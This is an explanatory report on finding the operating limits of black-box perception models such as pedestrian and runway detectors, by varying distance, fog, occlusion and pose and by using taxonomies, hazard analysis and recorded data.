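# How to find the operating limits of a black-box perception model by testing pose, occlusion and environment

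## What an operating boundary is and why it is hard to find

A perception model is a learned program that uses sensor data, usually camera images, to determine what is present and where. Automatic emergency braking in cars relies on such models, and engineers are developing others to help land aircraft and watch railway tracks. A model may find nearly every pedestrian at 20 metres in daylight but miss most of them at 60 metres in fog. Its operating boundary separates the conditions in which it is reliable enough for its job from those in which it is not. Developers need to know this boundary because it determines when a vehicle should slow down, hand control to a person or not set out at all. Testers cannot work out the boundary from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they have to find it by experiment.

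### Detectors and correct detections

The kind of perception model that testers study most is the object detector. For each object it finds in an image, a detector outputs a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Testers then compare the box with the true box, which a human annotator has drawn or a simulator has computed. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

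IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If the predicted box has the right size but sits a quarter of its width too far to the left, the IoU is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. That passes the common threshold of 0.5 but fails a stricter one of 0.7. The system also discards every box whose confidence score falls below a second threshold. A correct detection is a box with the right label, enough overlap and a high enough confidence score. A real object without such a box is a false negative, or miss, and a box that matches no real object is a false positive.

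The IoU threshold and the confidence threshold are both choices. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) required an IoU of 0.7 from a runway detector for camera-guided landing, because a landing aircraft needs accurate positions. They set the confidence threshold at 0.695. On 2,212 synthetic images, the detector found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were correct. Different thresholds would have given different percentages for the same detector and images.

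Counting correct detections does not capture every perception error. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes errors of existence (the model misses a road user), classification (it labels a pedestrian as a cyclist) and state (it underestimates a speed). The count captures the first two and, through the overlap, errors of position in the image, but not errors of speed.

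In black-box testing, the tester feeds images to the model and judges it only by the boxes, labels and scores it returns. Sometimes this is the only option because the supplier keeps the model's internals secret. *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2024) uses black-box testing because studying the inside of a network takes too long to cover the full variety of conditions in which a vehicle must work. Confidence scores can't replace this testing, because the detector gives them only for objects it has found. *SAFARI* (2026), a paper on autonomous inspection, notes that its detector gives no estimate of how often it misses an object that is there.

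### Detection probability and the edge of the acceptable set

Let x stand for the conditions that the tester controls, for example a pedestrian at 40 metres in fog with 50 metres of visibility. Two images taken under the same x still differ in clothing, background and much else. The detection probability p(x) is the chance that the model correctly detects the object in an image drawn at random from all those that share x. If the task requires a probability of at least r, the acceptable set is

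A = {x : p(x) ≥ r}

and the operating boundary is the edge of A. The value of r has to come from outside the model, for instance from the distance a car needs to stop. Regulation rarely supplies it directly. The UN regulation on automated driving systems, which UN News (2026) reported in June, requires the vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human, and it is left to engineers to work out what this demands of a detector.

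The example in the table shows how much the boundary depends on such choices. Its probabilities are invented, but its fog levels come from *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026), which added synthetic fog to road images to find where perception begins to degrade. In each cell, the first number is for a confidence threshold of 0.5 and the second is for 0.7.

| Distance to pedestrian | Clear air | 75 m visibility | 50 m visibility | 30 m visibility |
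|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| 20 m | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.66 |
| 30 m | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.72 | 0.51 / 0.31 |
| 40 m | 0.96 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.45 | 0.20 / 0.08 |

The same detector has different operating limits depending on the confidence threshold and the required probability. With a threshold of 0.5 and a required probability of 0.90, it is acceptable out to at least 40 metres in clear air, and to 30, 20 and 10 metres as the fog thickens. Raising the required probability to 0.97 brings the limit 10 metres closer in every condition, so no tested distance qualifies in the densest fog. If the developer keeps the requirement at 0.90 but raises the confidence threshold to 0.7, perhaps to get rid of false alarms, the limits become 30, 20, 10 and 10 metres.

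Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, measured such a boundary along one dimension, distance. They drove an instrumented car towards a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian on a test track in Virginia, in daylight and at night, with and without artificial rain. For each image they multiplied IoU by confidence to get a quality score. Their metric is the farthest distance at which the probability of exceeding a chosen score is still above a chosen level. Averaged over a range of both thresholds, the detector Grounding DINO reliably found the sedan out to 92.7 metres in clear daylight, 86.6 in daylight rain and 29.6 on a rainy night. A single detector can have a different boundary for each function that uses it, because the functions need different thresholds. They suggest low thresholds for emergency braking, where an early detection is useful even if it is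 uncertain, and high ones for lane keeping at speed, where a false alarm can destabilise the vehicle.

### Specification, training range and conditions in use

The operating boundary is different from the operational design domain (ODD), which is a specification, though people often confuse the two. The engineering body SAE defines the ODD as the conditions in which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function", including limits of weather, geography and time of day. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a short example for a model that looks for welding defects, in which experts specified image brightness, a rotation between −30 and +30 degrees and a shift of the part by up to 5 millimetres. A developer can write an ODD before the model exists, but can only find the boundary by measuring the finished model. Those measurements may lead the developer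 to revise the ODD. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) allows for a narrower ODD where data are scarce or the model performs poorly.

The runway detector shows how far the two can diverge. Its ODD included a cone of permitted aircraft positions and angles, and Dario and colleagues trained it only on images from inside that cone. Their published rates imply that about four fifths of the test images also lay inside it. The detector made an error on roughly 19.6% of these and 22.4% of the images outside, so knowing that an image lay inside the cone told one very little about whether the detector would get it right. These figures shouldn't be taken as typical of landing systems, because the detector was small, the pass criterion was strict, and the check against the ODD covered only geometry.

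A model can fail on inputs within the range of its training data, so that range is a poor substitute for the operating boundary. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, whether or not they resemble the training data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered about half a million images of 3D objects to train image classifiers. They sampled camera and lighting evenly over a known range, so gaps in the training range cannot explain the failures they found. They took images that a network had classified correctly and searched nearby camera positions for a failure. They found one in 71% of cases, after moving the camera by 1.83% on average. Changes of lighting produced failures in 42% of cases. Even the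 better architectures were only about 75 to 82% accurate, so failures were fairly common before the search.

A model can also work on inputs unlike its training data. The runway detector had trained on clear images, but when Dario and colleagues added heavy simulated fog to their test images, it still handled about 71% of them without error, compared with 80% without the fog. A rule that rejected every image unlike the training data would have discarded mostly good results.

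*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how the conditions a system meets in use drift away from what its designers assumed, for example when a model trained on daytime images is used at night or when fog exceeds the expected maximum. This drift changes how often the system ends up on the wrong side of the boundary, but it doesn't move the boundary. Suppose cars encounter pedestrians at 40 metres only in clear air or the densest fog. With the lower confidence threshold in the table, the average detection rate is 95.2% if fog makes up 1% of encounters and falls to 88.4% if it makes up 10%, although no p(x) has changed. Similarly, a fleet in a dry region could build up years of excellent records without anyone learning where its detector fails in fog.

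### Why the boundary is hard to find

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that developers should spend less effort refining the ODD that people write and more on finding where the model actually works. They say they are unsure how feasible this is, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

Testers of ordinary software can read the specification and test on either side of each limit it mentions, but nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. For perception, as Hoss and colleagues report, the closest thing to a full specification is the training set itself, so testing remains incomplete in principle. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, implicitly assumes a complete specification. Human intuition is not a very good substitute for one. Ryan and McDermid show a widely used detector labelling a piece of street art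 as a bus, and warn that conditions people find difficult, such as fog and rain, may not be equally difficult for the model.

p(x) may also change abruptly or reverse direction between tested points. In Jiang and colleagues' track tests on a rainy night, switching on streetlights shortened the average reliable distance for the dummy pedestrian in all five detectors (from 24.2 to 13.6 metres for GLIP), but lengthened it for the sedan in four of the five. The tests used one track and one dummy, whose plastic poncho made it more visible, so the streetlight result may not apply to real pedestrians. It is still a counterexample to the assumption that more light is always safer. Simple geometry can mislead as well. In *SAFARI*'s field missions, detections of small objects were already rare at about 3.6 metres, although the expected-size model predicted that detectability would not reach zero until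 about 8 metres.

If p(x) is not smooth, a pass at 20 metres and a failure at 40 show only that p(x) crosses the requirement somewhere in between. The model could also fail at 12 metres. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can trace the boundary of a pass/fail function to within a chosen tolerance, but the method assumes that a continuous boundary exists and works only in two dimensions.

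Two dimensions are far too few, but each added factor multiplies the number of combinations to test. Ten factors with five levels each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million, and a hundred images of each would total nearly a billion. The landing cone alone has six parameters, so ten levels of each give a million combinations, even without weather. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation.

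Some researchers instead measure how many of a network's internal neurons a test set activates. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites experiments that found no significant correlation between this coverage and performance or robustness, and notes that a high score may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) found that a measure of input diversity revealed faults far better than neuron coverage did. A count of active neurons also cannot be converted into metres of distance or of visibility in fog.

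Results can vary even within a single cell. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, tested how three 2023 car models braked for a dummy in different clothes. According to the magazine Safety+Health, the cars approached at 25 mph, with no road lighting and with two levels of illumination. The motoring site carsales reported that some systems did worse when the dummy wore reflective strips than when it wore plain black. These were tests of whole braking systems, so the detector may not be at fault. But a tester who had recorded only speed and lighting would have seen the same cell pass on one run and fail on the next, with no visible reason. p(x) therefore depends on which clothes, bodies and backgrounds the tester samples from, and a few images give a poor estimate of it. A cell with a true detection probability of 0.85 will produce at least 18 correct detections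 out of 20 about 40% of the time, and so appear to meet a requirement of 0.90.

Finally, the boundary is specific to one set of weights. Guérin and colleagues note that a network with different weights will probably have a different scope, and developers retrain often. Madan and colleagues found a rather extreme example, using simple 20-dimensional data instead of images. Their search for nearby failures in one network succeeded only 14% of the time. When they retrained the network, changing only the random starting weights, the search succeeded 99% of the time. Detectors on real images may well be more stable, but a team that retrains its model can't assume this and has to test again before relying on the old boundary.

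## Choosing which conditions to vary

The detection probability p(x) depends on x, the list of conditions that the tester chooses before testing starts and controls during it. Any condition left off the list becomes part of the uncontrolled variation within each cell, and the test images may or may not include it. Because the possible conditions are unlimited, the tester has to choose a finite set of factors, such as distance and fog, and give each a few levels, such as 20 metres for distance or dense for fog. Testers can take factors from standard taxonomies, hazard analysis and recorded data.

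### Taxonomies of operating conditions

A taxonomy is a ready-made tree of conditions that a developer can use to write an ODD. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) is the international taxonomy for road vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions. Its main branches are scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). It drew on PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), from the British standards body, BSI. BSI withdrew that version in March 2025 and replaced it with *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard.

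The 2020 version is still useful to testers because it attaches numbers to everyday words. Day means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux, with low ambient light in between. Rain is light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50 and violent up to 100, and anything beyond that is a cloudburst. For fog, BSI uses the meteorological optical range (MOR), the distance over which air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. In uniform fog, the share of light that survives a distance d is

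0.05^(d/MOR)

Over a 40-metre path, 9% of the light gets through fog with a meteorological optical range (MOR) of 50 metres, but only 2% gets through if the MOR is 30 metres. Giving the MOR instead of just "dense fog" therefore lets a tester specify the same fog for a simulator and a test track.

The tester marks which conditions in the tree the ODD permits and notes the limit of each. Under BSI's rules, a developer who permits a broad category also permits everything beneath it, so a vehicle cleared for "particulates" has to cope with smoke and volcanic ash as well as fog. The tester then chooses test levels inside, at and slightly beyond each limit. ISO also calls for tests outside the ODD to make sure that nobody can misuse the system there.

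The standard bands are a poor substitute for the vehicle's own limits. BSI's example is a trial in a London park with an ODD that allowed up to 10 mm of rain per hour, which is near the bottom of the "heavy" band. A tester who took one level from the middle of each band would test that band at about 29 mm per hour and learn little about performance at 10 mm.

The car industry has long used a similar procedure, the classification tree method, in which testers split each input into classes and build test cases from combinations of classes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues that an ODD is too complex for a tree and proposes a probabilistic model. Conditions depend on each other in ways that a simple checklist cannot easily express. BSI gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain.

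A taxonomy also gives little indication of which conditions matter to a particular camera. BSI treats all its attributes as equally important. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri use regulation to narrow the choice. The UN rules for automated lane keeping require a forward detection range of at least 150 metres at 130 km/h. In a simulator, their camera reached 204.8 metres by day but only 135.0 metres at night, so they excluded night driving at that speed. Adding a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, raised the night range to 193.4 metres. This kind of screening can rule out whole groups of conditions before detailed testing begins. But they demonstrated it in only one simulated scene. The UN rules also set different ranges for different speeds, so the camera alone might still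 qualify at night in a slower vehicle.

For a pedestrian detector, the tree's omissions are the more serious problem. The 2020 taxonomy includes pedestrians as a type of road user but has no attributes for which way they face, whether they are standing or lying down, or how much of them a parked car hides. The scope of the newer guide, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes extra attributes for vulnerable road users. Even so, a taxonomy of driving conditions is not designed to list everything that makes a person hard to see.

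### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis starts from the ways in which perception could fail. In the car industry it falls partly under ISO 21448, the standard for harm that occurs even though no component has broken, for instance because a detector isn't good enough for the situation. The standard's central term is the triggering condition: a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction which contributes to hazardous behaviour. (The full definition also covers a failure to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse.)

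A triggering condition causes harm only when combined with a weakness in the system. Low sun behind a pedestrian is a triggering condition if the camera overexposes, the detector misses the silhouette and the car fails to brake, but it is harmless to a system that copes with glare. Black-box testers don't know the model's weaknesses in advance, so they have to list candidate triggering conditions and test which ones make the system fail.

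In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) produced a public list of candidate conditions for computer vision. They used the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method in which experts apply a fixed set of prompts, called guide words, to each part of a system and ask how it could deviate from what was intended. They chose HAZOP over other risk analyses because it works when people know little about the system at the start, and the guide words help them think of problems.

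Their model of vision follows the flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, interacts with objects, perhaps several times, and enters a camera, which converts it into data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything that causes a loss of information along the way. The model has seven "locations": light sources, the medium, the single object, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. The team described these with 52 parameters. The medium's parameters, for example, are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

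Seven of the 17 guide words are standard in any HAZOP: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. The team added ten for space and time, such as "close/remote" and "faster/slower". The table gives some of the results.

| Guide word | Applied to | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| More | Intensity of a light source | Overexposed objects |
| No | Texture of an object | A uniform surface with nothing to match between two images |
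| Less | Exposure time of the camera | Details lost to underexposure |
| Part of | An object | Another object hides part of it |
| In front of / behind | Two objects | One hides the other completely |
| Spatial periodic | Positions of objects | The algorithm confuses identical objects in a regular row |

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words give 884 combinations. At least three authors worked through each location, and the contributors then compared their interpretations. The exercise took a year. Some combinations, such as "remote" applied to the camera's electronics, meant nothing, while others had several meanings. The final list had 947 entries.

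Zendel and colleagues tested the list on stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points between two images. Six experts judged 289 of the entries relevant and 552 not applicable, and could not decide the remaining 106 from the images alone. The researchers then looked for the relevant hazards in three widely used test sets and found 34 in the 2006 Middlebury set of indoor scenes, 57 in its 2014 successor and 76 in KITTI, a set of road scenes. Even KITTI covered only about 26% of the relevant hazards. Most of the hazards they found involved exposure, lack of texture or occlusion. Many effects of the medium, the sensor and multiple light sources were absent from all three sets, so developers could not use scores on these sets to judge performance under those conditions.

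The team next checked whether the hazards affected accuracy. They outlined hazardous areas in the images, ran six stereo algorithms and counted the pixels where the estimated shift between the two images was wrong by more than two pixels. Across the 18 pairings of algorithm and test set, the error rate inside the outlines averaged about 1.6 times the rate for whole images, with a range of 1.05 to 2.23. Randomly placed patches of the same size had roughly the same error rate as whole images, so the small size of the outlined areas does not explain the difference. The results for KITTI were erratic, partly because the laser scanner that supplied the true distances had trouble measuring the same dark, shiny and transparent surfaces. It had valid measurements for 45.7% of pixels overall but 37.4% in the hazardous areas.

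This is decent evidence that experts with a checklist can point to difficult parts of an image. The comparison only covered areas they had marked, so it can't show whether they overlooked other difficult parts. The six algorithms also predate the learned detectors that cars now use, which may fail on different things.

*Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, a later study by Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, extended the list to lidar by adding the laser emitter as a new location and two parameters for combining individual distance measurements into a single 3D picture. Five experts identified 136 hazards, each linked to an existing one for stereo cameras. To find out whether lidar would still work when the camera did not, the researchers used image classifiers to pick out 3,455 suspect frames from about 41,000 in a public driving dataset, then inspected the lidar data by hand. Of 639 frames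 flagged for particles, many of them showing spray from wet motorways, 426 also had degraded lidar data. Of 2,691 frames flagged for overexposure, only 228 did, mostly because the overexposed area was sky, where lidar has nothing to measure. A tester who combines the two sensors therefore can't leave out spray on the assumption that lidar will compensate.

### Recorded data

Recordings can show which conditions a vehicle actually encounters and help check lists that people have written. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) uses them to plan datasets for urban driving. The developers compare the ODD they have defined with the conditions in their existing recordings, identify what is missing and plan new drives to collect it. If nobody noted the weather or road type at the time, they can look it up in weather archives and online maps, with some loss of accuracy.

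Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, go further and derive the ODD itself from recordings. They treat each recorded set of conditions as a point in a space with one dimension per measured quantity. Around each point xᵢ they place a bell-shaped function that gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ)

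Here k runs over the measured quantities, and vᵢₖ sets how far the influence of the point extends along each of them. The method calculates these widths from the distances between neighbouring points, so that the functions bridge the gaps in well-recorded regions while isolated points have little influence. It then combines the scores:

α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two recorded points give a new condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5, its combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD if this score reaches a threshold. The method uses held-back recordings to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of future conditions, provided those resemble the recorded ones. If developers know certain conditions lie outside the ODD, the method shrinks the most influential functions nearby until the scores there are low enough.

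The paper compares this method with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every recorded point. On an artificial banana-shaped region, the method's overlap (IoU) with the true region was 0.775, against 0.338 for the hull. On a ring the two were about equal, at 0.892 and 0.898, although the hull filled in the hole. A more realistic trial used 622,110 recorded states from a prototype system that prevents mid-air collisions by telling aircraft to climb or descend. Over 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But with a threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid conditions, it accepted only 59% of the test points that were inside, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the ODD. The figure was 46% for the system's horizontal counterpart.

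An ODD derived in this way describes the conditions in which a system has operated. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, it includes any unsafe conditions in the records and omits valid ones that nobody recorded. Camera testing is harder because a street scene, unlike a collision avoidance system, has no short list of numerical inputs, so someone must decide what to measure before applying the method. The method can reveal the ranges and combinations of known factors, but it cannot add a factor that nobody recorded. It may also perform poorly when there are many factors and few data. In a sparse five-dimensional example with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the overlap with the true region was at most 0.029 under the default rule for the widths.

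### A factor table for a pedestrian detector

The running example in the rest of the report is a forward-facing car camera whose detector must find pedestrians. The table lists the factors for this example. Distance comes from the task, since the car needs room to stop. Illumination, fog and rain come from the taxonomies. The others come from applying guide words to the pedestrian. "Reverse" suggests someone facing away, "other than" suggests someone lying in the road, and "part of" suggests someone half hidden by a parked car.

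| Factor | Number of levels | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 6 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 m |
| Heading | 8 | 0° (facing the camera) to 315°, in steps of 45° |
| Posture | 4 | Standing, walking, crouching, lying |
| Occluded fraction | 5 | 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% |
| Occluded region | 4 | None, legs, torso, head |
| Illumination | 4 | Day, dusk, night with street lighting, night without |
| Fog | 4 | Clear air; MOR of 75, 50 and 30 m |
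| Rain | 3 | None, moderate (5 mm/h), heavy (25 mm/h) |

The occluded region is the part of the body where the cover starts. Cover that starts at the head has to extend down the body to hide 80% of the person.

The two occlusion factors are not independent, because the region is "none" exactly when the fraction is 0. Of the 20 pairings of fraction and region, 13 are possible: one without occlusion, and three regions for each of the four other fractions. Testers have to give such constraints to any software that generates their tests, or some tests will require impossible scenes. With this constraint, the table still has 119,808 valid cells.

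### Missing factors and coarse levels

Everything that follows from the table depends on the table being complete, which nobody can show. ISO accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover everything that can occur where a vehicle operates. The table above omits dirt on the windscreen and low sun shining into the lens, although BSI lists the position of the sun. It also omits clothing, which affected the results of the IIHS braking tests.

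A good average can hide the effect of a factor missing from the list of conditions to vary. Suppose that, within one cell, a detector finds 98% of pedestrians in ordinary clothes but only 40% of those wearing reflective strips (the figures are invented). If 5% of the pedestrians in the test images wear strips, the measured detection rate is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 95%, and the cell meets a requirement of 90%. Near roadworks where half the people wear strips, the rate would be 69%.

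Testers can look for missing factors by varying things the table doesn't specify and checking whether the misses cluster. For example, they might photograph ten people ten times each under the conditions of one cell and find that the model misses the person in 20 of the 100 images. If every image had the same independent 20% chance of a miss, the chance of missing a particular person all ten times would be about one in ten million. If two people account for all 20 misses, something about them matters, and the tester can look for what they have in common and add it to the table. A hundred images of a single person could not reveal this. The method can't find a factor that is absent from all the images, so testers also need analysts with different backgrounds and reports from vehicles in use. Zendel and colleagues intended to keep updating their list with such reports.

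Testers can use generic shapes as obstacles instead of listing every object that might fall off a lorry. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, divide the ODD into small sections, use plain cubes of different sizes as obstacles, and record whether the vehicle stops safely or crashes. This method suits a system that should stop for any obstacle, but cubes can't replace variations in posture or clothing in tests of a pedestrian detector, which isn't expected to label a cube as a person.

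Tests can miss a failure even when they vary the right factor, if the levels are too far apart. Zendel, Huemer and colleagues found this in laboratory tests of a lidar. A surface sprayed black gave accurate distances when the sensor faced it squarely, but at 45 degrees 53% of the measured points were outliers. Powerful infrared lamps had no noticeable effect when they lit the target, but caused gaps in the data when they pointed at the sensor. A test plan that used a single angle and treated extra light as a yes-or-no condition could have missed both problems.

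The same could happen with the pedestrian's heading. Suppose the detector fails over a 20-degree range of headings, and the tester tries only multiples of 45 degrees. If the range could lie anywhere, the chance that it falls entirely between two tested headings is 1 − 20/45, or 56%. More images at the same eight headings would not help. It is better to treat each level as an interval and draw a new heading from it at random for every image. If one interval contains the whole range, ten random headings from that interval would all miss the range only about 0.3% of the time. However, each cell's detection probability then becomes an average over its interval, so a narrow failure may show up as a few misses among many successes. Testers therefore need to record the exact heading, distance and rainfall of every image as well as its level, so they can see where the misses fall and divide the interval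 there.

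## Varying pose

Distance, heading and posture, the first three factors in the pedestrian table, all describe pose. For a rigid object such as a bus, six numbers fix the pose relative to the camera. Three are translations, which give how far away the object is, how far to the side, and how far up or down. The other three are rotations, called yaw (turning about the vertical axis), pitch (tipping the front up or down) and roll (tilting sideways). A human body also needs an angle for every joint.

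### Which dimensions are free

Few applications need the whole of this space. A pedestrian standing on a flat road can vary in distance, sideways position and heading, but the road fixes their vertical position. Sideways position is uncontrolled in the factor table, so testers should at least record it. For someone lying in the road, heading is the direction of the body's long axis, and the person may also be face up, face down or on one side.

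An aircraft's pose on approach can vary in all six dimensions, but only within narrow limits. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a set of synthetic runway images, places the camera between 6,000 and 280 metres from the start of the runway and allows pitch from −15 to +5 degrees. At the far end of the approach, yaw can reach 24 degrees and roll 30 degrees in either direction. Even this range, the widest in the dataset, covers only about 0.4% of all orientations if they count equally. It is still some 18 times as large as the range in the first version, *LARD* (2023), so a detector that passed on the old range would still need testing on most of the new one.

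In *Archangel*, Shen, Lee and colleagues (2022) flew a drone in circles around people and mannequins, at heights and radii from 15 to 50 metres in steps of 5. The camera's viewing angle ranged from 17 to 73 degrees below horizontal.

Distance matters mainly because it sets the object's size in the image. For a simple pinhole camera, an object of height H at distance Z has a height in pixels of

h = f × H / Z, where f = (W/2) / tan(θ/2)

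Here W is the width of the image in pixels and θ is the camera's horizontal angle of view. The images in *LARD 2.0* are 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, so f is 887 pixels. With the same camera, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall would be 151 pixels tall at 10 metres, 75 at 20 metres and 25 at 60 metres. Equal steps in distance therefore change the pedestrian's size in the image by very different amounts. The pedestrian's height shrinks by 75 pixels between 10 and 20 metres, but by only 5 between 50 and 60 metres.

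### Sampling orientations evenly

When an object could appear at any angle, drawing yaw, pitch and roll (a set of Euler angles) evenly from their ranges favours some orientations over others. If the camera is a point on a globe around the object, yaw is its longitude and pitch is its latitude. The lines of longitude converge at the poles, so evenly drawn angles produce views that crowd together there. About 11% of the views (20/180) fall within 10 degrees of a pole, although these areas make up only 1.5% of the globe's surface.

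Another plausible method is to pick a random axis and then turn the object about it by a random angle of up to 180 degrees. This gives too many small rotations. *Automatic indexing of wide-band quasi-Laue neutron diffraction patterns of large unit cells* (2026), a paper on finding the unknown orientation of a crystal, gives the correct share of rotations smaller than an angle ω (in radians):

F(ω) = (ω − sin ω) / π

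Only 0.75% of evenly spread rotations are smaller than 30 degrees, but drawing the angle evenly would make it 17%.

A correct method is almost as simple. As *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2020) explains, the tester draws four numbers from a normal distribution and divides each by the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is a unit quaternion, a standard way to encode a rotation. For a fixed set of n orientations that is more even than random draws, Alexa (2022), in *Super-Fibonacci Spirals*, gives a short formula. For each i from 0 to n − 1, let s = i + ½ and t = s/n. The quaternion is then

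(√t sin α, √t cos α, √(1−t) sin β, √(1−t) cos β), with α = 2πs/√2 and β = 2πs/1.5338

These sets were at least ten times better than random ones by a standard measure of unevenness. A fixed set also lets testers compare two versions of a detector on the same poses.

Covering every orientation with an even grid, at about 10 degrees between neighbours, takes roughly 15,000 poses, whereas a standing pedestrian needs only 36 headings at the same spacing.

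### Strike (with) a Pose

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers across the whole pose space, including poses that hardly ever occur on a road. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30, of which 20 were vehicles and 10 were street objects such as traffic lights. Each belonged to a class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They mainly tested Inception-v3, a network that gives a whole image one of 1,000 labels. They used a plain background so that the network couldn't use the scenery to identify the object.

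They first rendered 36 ordinary views of each object, upright, at three distances and twelve headings. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these correctly, compared with 77.45% of real ImageNet photographs. They then drew random poses, choosing each rotation angle uniformly from the full circle and placing the object anywhere in view down to a depth of 28 units. For the median object, the network labelled only 3.09% of these poses correctly. Its accuracy on the ordinary views suggests that render quality was not the main cause of the errors, although renders and photographs can still differ in other ways. Brighter or darker lighting typically changed an object's accuracy by about two percentage points.

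The team also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong label, such as a fire truck that the network calls a fireboat. Their most successful method estimated gradients by finite differences. It moves one pose parameter w slightly up and slightly down, renders both images, and uses the outputs to estimate a slope:

∂L/∂w ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h

L measures how far the network is from giving the chosen wrong label, and h was 0.001. Together, the slopes for all the parameters show which way to move the object. After 100 such moves, the search reached the chosen label in a median of 92% of trials, compared with 78% for random search. Black-box testers can use this method if the model returns its scores, because it requires no access to the network's internals. A variant that passed gradients through the network and a special renderer needs the weights, and it succeeded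 in only 32% of trials because its gradients were noisy.

To measure sensitivity, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses of each object that the network had labelled correctly, then changed one parameter at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 10.31 degrees of yaw, 8.02 of pitch or 9.17 of roll. A sideways shift of two pixels could also cause an error. The starting poses came from the random draws, so many were probably unusual poses that the network only just recognised. It may tolerate larger changes from ordinary upright views. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested five newer networks, which still scored 91 to 100% on objects turned by 10 degrees from upright.

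The failures seemed to carry over to other models. Among the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled, the classifier AlexNet also mislabelled 99.9% and the classifier ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. The object detector YOLOv3 failed on 75.5%, in a test limited to the 13 objects whose classes it knew. The AlexNet result is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses. YOLOv3 has no such baseline, so its result shows that a detector can fail on many of these poses, but not that they were harder for it than random ones.

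Retraining helped only with familiar objects. After AlexNet trained on difficult poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on them fell to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on seven other objects from the same classes.

### What the 97% figure means

Alcorn and colleagues concluded from the median of 3.09% that networks misclassify 97% of an object's pose space. This figure is an average over poses, weighted in a way that bears little relation to what a car encounters. Only about 0.5% of their samples had the object within 10 degrees of upright. At least 70% placed it farther away than any of the ordinary views did, so many objects looked tiny. Drawing the angles evenly also gave extra weight to steep pitches, in which a vehicle nearly stands on its nose or tail.

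Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of poses. Suppose 99% of the buses that a camera sees resemble the ordinary views and 1% have random poses. The expected accuracy is 0.99 × 83.23% + 0.01 × 3.09%, or 82.4%. The random poses barely affect this average, but they could include an overturned bus across the road, for which the car needs to stop.

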